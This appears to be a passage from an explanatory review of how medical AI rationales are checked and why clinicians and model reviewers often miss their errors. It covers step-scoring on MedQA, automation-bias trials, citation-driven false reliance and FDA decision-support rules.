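The best result on MedQA came from rationales by Meerkat-8B, a small medical model.

| Way of choosing the answer | Correct answers |
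|---|---|
| One rationale (average of 64) | 66.65% |
| Most common answer among 64 | 76.04% |
| Highest total score among 64 | 80.35% |

Most of the improvement came from taking a vote, which requires no medical source. The step scores added 4.3 points. In an ablation, a version trained without retrieved passages beat older methods, and adding the passages improved it further.

A physician and two senior medical students also labelled 180 steps from six questions. On the harder questions, the correlation between their labels and Gemini's was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. An older method, which scores a step by whether continuing from it leads to the right answer, reached at most 0.34. It often marks a sound early step as wrong because the model makes a mistake later.

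However, six questions is a small sample, and Gemini was instructed to mark an explanation as wrong if it didn't match the correct answer. The trained model may therefore have learned partly to recognise wrong conclusions rather than false steps. When it scores new rationales, the search query includes one of them, picked at random. If that rationale supports the wrong diagnosis, the retrieved passages may support it too, as in the ehrlichiosis case.

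### What the literature cannot settle

A textbook can confirm that a collapsed lung leaves a visible edge on an X-ray, but not that a particular patient's X-ray shows one. In S-Chain, retrieved passages helped models classify brain scans but could not show whether a given patient's hippocampus had shrunk. This is a serious gap for image questions, because visual errors were the most common kind in ClinHallu. To catch them, a person or another model has to check the explanation against the image itself.

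A conclusion can also fail even when every claim cited for it is supported. Suppose the model in the diabetes example writes: "The patient has type 2 diabetes. Metformin is a standard first drug for type 2 diabetes. He should therefore start metformin." The record supports the first sentence and guidelines support the second. A checker that verifies only those two sentences will approve the argument, although the missing eGFR makes its conclusion dangerous. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the claims in an answer can't measure what the answer leaves out.

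One remedy is to search for reasons against the conclusion as well as support for it. A search for "when should doctors avoid metformin?" would return sources that mention kidney disease, and the system could then look for it in the patient's record. The system would have to base that search on the recommendation, because no sentence in the rationale would prompt it.

Source checks don't test faithfulness either. Revision can make an unfaithful explanation more convincing by replacing an invented reason with a true, well-cited one that the model didn't use to reach its answer.

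## How often reviewers miss the errors

All of these filters depend on a reviewer noticing the fault, and a persuasive rationale can make the reviewer stop looking.

### Model reviewers and cancer scans

In May 2026, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Med-StepBench*, measured how well models recognise false statements about cancer scans. They used 12,500 whole-body scans from a hospital in Vietnam. Each scan combines CT, which shows anatomy, with PET, which shows where a radioactive tracer collects, as it often does in tumours. The statements cover four steps in reading a scan:

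1. which organs the image shows;
2. whether there is an abnormality, and where;
3. its features, such as size and tracer uptake;
4. the diagnosis.

The true statements come from the radiologists' reports. The researchers made the false ones by changing a detail, such as a measurement or the name of the disease. The model takes the image and one statement as input and predicts whether they match.

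The collection has just over a million image–statement pairs, but 97% of them belong to the first step, where the strongest models make almost no mistakes. In the last two steps, half of the statements are false, so a model that labeled every statement false would get an F1 score of 0.67. The best English-language F1 scores without extra information were 0.72 and 0.73.

Nguyen and colleagues then added plausible but misleading rationales, written either by a language model or by a clinician. They report two measures:

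recall = false statements flagged ÷ all false statements

precision = false statements flagged ÷ all statements flagged

The table gives recall, with precision in brackets. Med-Flamingo and the two versions of MedM-VL are medical models.

| Model | No rationale | Model's rationale | Clinician's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 (0.50) | 0.96 (0.51) | 0.70 (0.48) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 (0.50) | 0.98 (0.53) | 0.74 (0.47) |
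| Med-Flamingo | 0.84 (0.49) | 0.24 (0.20) | 0.76 (0.43) |
| MedM-VL 3D | 0.90 (0.48) | 0.86 (0.47) | 0.72 (0.42) |
| MedM-VL 2D | 0.60 (0.38) | 0.57 (0.36) | 0.58 (0.37) |

Clinicians' rationales lowered recall for all five models, though only slightly for MedM-VL 2D. Model-written rationales had no consistent effect. They raised recall for both Gemini models but made Med-Flamingo miss three quarters of the false statements. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clinicians' text is more persuasive because it resembles the reports that models learned from. They didn't test this, which they could have done by, for instance, rewriting the same rationale in two styles.

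Precision near one half means that about half of the flags are false alarms. Given 100 false and 100 true statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a rationale would flag 88 of the false ones and about 88 of the true ones, so its flags don't help separate false statements from true ones. With a clinician's rationale, it would flag 70 of the false statements and about 76 of the true ones. The rationale mostly made it flag fewer statements of both kinds, rather than making it worse at telling them apart. Med-Flamingo with a model's rationale did much worse than guessing, since it would flag 24 of the false statements and 96 of the true ones.

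These counts assume equal numbers of true and false statements, as in the last two steps. The paper doesn't give the mix for this experiment, and if true statements were more common, precision of one half would be somewhat better than chance. Even so, a system that rewrote everything Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged would also rewrite a large share of the correct statements, so a high recall score alone would make these models look like better reviewers than they are.

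### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, April 2026) tested for this bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically.

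Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points, with a plausible range of 10.0 to 26.6. A broader score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. Three physicians assigned these scores without knowing which group each participant was in.

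The averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, since half of the second group's cases had no inserted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group's accuracy on the three with errors was about 62%. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because consulting the model was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

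However, nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the first group. The trial also measured only diagnoses, so a physician who noticed an error but couldn't think of a better diagnosis would count the same as one who noticed nothing.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues measured detection more directly by asking primary care physicians to edit AI-drafted replies to patients. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. According to Epocrates, they sent 35–45% of these drafts unedited, and 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe. The study was small, as between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal properly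 with the errors, which implies a total of about 20.

Editing a draft doesn't prove that the doctor has checked it. If two thirds of the faulty drafts kept their errors but at most 45% went out unedited, physicians must have edited many drafts without removing the error. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts in live use nearly always needed changes before clinicians could send them.

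Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

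| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that even very experienced radiologists, with the image in front of them, often failed to overrule a wrong category. They don't predict how often errors would get through in a hospital, because the product didn't exist.

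### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

To learn whether an explanation makes this better or worse, researchers have to give some doctors an answer alone and others the same answer with reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, came close to this design. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The others received one of these from GPT-4:

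- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason;
- a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

The chain of thought helped most. Radiologists who received it were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis. Neither of the other formats clearly improved accuracy over no AI.

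Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model don't fully support this.

| Model's diagnosis | Model's explanation | Diagnosis only | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
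| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

(The "diagnosis only" outputs often included a brief remark, which is why they have an explanation to grade. For the lists, the table counts agreement with the first diagnosis.)

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with a chain of thought as with almost no explanation, so the reasoning didn't help them reject wrong answers. Its clearest advantage was over the list of five diagnoses, whose first entry radiologists followed most of the time even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others.

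Some of the gain from the chain of thought came from better answers. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score from 15 to 16 cases out of 20, and one extra correct case can add up to five percentage points to a radiologist's accuracy. The chain-of-thought group still did better than the others in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right. But when the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the chain of thought had no significant effect. That comparison also leaves out cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

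When the diagnosis was right but the chain of thought contained an error (second row), radiologists agreed with the diagnosis 94% of the time. They may have noticed the error and accepted the diagnosis for their own reasons, but the study recorded only their diagnoses. A doctor's agreement with an answer is therefore no evidence that the doctor has approved the explanation.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

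Citations should be easier to check than free-form reasoning, because the reader can compare the answer with a passage. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, and after each one saw the answer of a retrieval system called CORA, with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

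Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. The danger is in the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| What the physician did | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

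Physicians were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them, and they were worse at telling the two apart. They accepted right answers 26 points more often than wrong ones without apparent support, but 12 points more often with apparent support.

It is still sensible to trust an answer more when a citation supports it. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Reviewers who rely on citations can be misled by the few wrong answers that come with a convincing passage, such as one that covers the right disease and drug but doesn't settle the question.

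The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused physicians to give up right answers. The researchers didn't control which citations seemed supportive, and a physician who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for CORA's answer. The physician was initially right and the model wrong in only 48 decisions. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the overall gain in accuracy may come from the answers, the passages, or a second look at the question.

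### Who is misled, and when explanations help

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

More experienced readers can do better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. This is the best result for physicians in any of these experiments, and it conflicts with the Pakistan and mammogram results. Case difficulty may partly explain the conflict,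 since doctors can check the advice against their own diagnosis only when they can make one unaided.

Other kinds of explanation have also produced some good results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found the improvement described in its title, but clinicians reported slightly less trust in the system when it showed how much each feature had contributed than when it showed the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

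Highlighting the image regions behind an AI prediction may help readers doubt a wrong answer. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, seeing either an AI prediction alone or the prediction with the regions that had influenced it highlighted. After a wrong prediction, average confidence fell by 0.154 with highlighting and 0.056 without. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409 with highlighting and 0.296 without. Both differences favor highlighting, but the margins of error are large, and a change in confidence doesn't necessarily mean a corrected diagnosis.

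Across a broader set of studies, the effect of explanations is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, counted 13 studies that compared performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review also mentions two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice, which is what a useful explanation should achieve. The systems varied widely, and many of the explanations were not written rationales, so the count doesn't show which format works best.

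### Why checking has to be cheap

In the essay *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) divides checking an AI's answer into three tasks. The doctor confirms first that the cited sources exist and contain the stated information, then that the model has interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows and suits the individual patient. The first task is simple, but the last can require the doctor to rebuild the whole argument, and Ashoo asks why anyone would then use the AI at all.

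A rough formula shows when a model saves time:

time with the model = reading time + checking time + share of answers rejected × time to do the work unaided

Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to work through a case unaided. With a model's explanation, the doctor spends one minute reading it and three checking it, then rejects 20% of the answers and starts those cases again, which adds an average of two minutes per case. The average is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 minutes, four fewer than working unaided. If the doctor can only check the explanation by repeating the whole analysis, the total is 1 + 10 = 11 minutes, one more than working unaided.

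A full second analysis can still be worthwhile for accuracy. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered before seeing the model's advice. This caught some of their mistakes but saved them no work.

Time savings have been modest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians spent 519 seconds per case with a language model and 565 with conventional resources, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A larger saving would not necessarily be an improvement, because doctors can also save time by not checking the model's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. The explanations that are hardest to check may therefore get the least scrutiny.

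A format makes checking easier if it gives the doctor less material to examine, but each format also directs attention away from something.

| Format | What the doctor can check quickly | What the doctor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | Whether the finding is in the box | Findings outside the box |
| Quoted passage beside each claim | Whether the passage establishes the claim | Exceptions and contrary evidence that the model left out |
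| Link to a dated record entry | Whether the entry matches the claim | Errors and gaps in the record |
| Short steps with stated premises | Whether each step follows | A false premise, or a cue that the model used but didn't mention |

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar trade-off in cancer staging. Radiologists used three kinds of explanation and then gave interviews. One kind let them verify individual lesions, which exposed local errors but gave them little insight into how the system had reached the cancer stage. Another followed clinical reasoning and earned the most trust, but took more mental effort. That trust may not be an advantage, since a format that feels familiar could also make errors easier to accept.

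Chanda and colleagues propose that systems warn the reader when the search found little, indicate whether a passage proves the answer or merely shares its subject, and require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. The check would add time to every disagreement. They recommend a trial that varies the quality of the citation and the correctness of the answer separately, but none of the three proposals has been tested in one.

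### What US regulation expects of clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support software relies heavily on clinicians' review for one class of products. It interprets the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, so a model that reads X-rays can't qualify no matter how good its explanations are. A text-based tool's explanations can therefore affect whether it is regulated as a device. But the review condition is about whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, and the physicians in these trials usually could and still accepted wrong answers.
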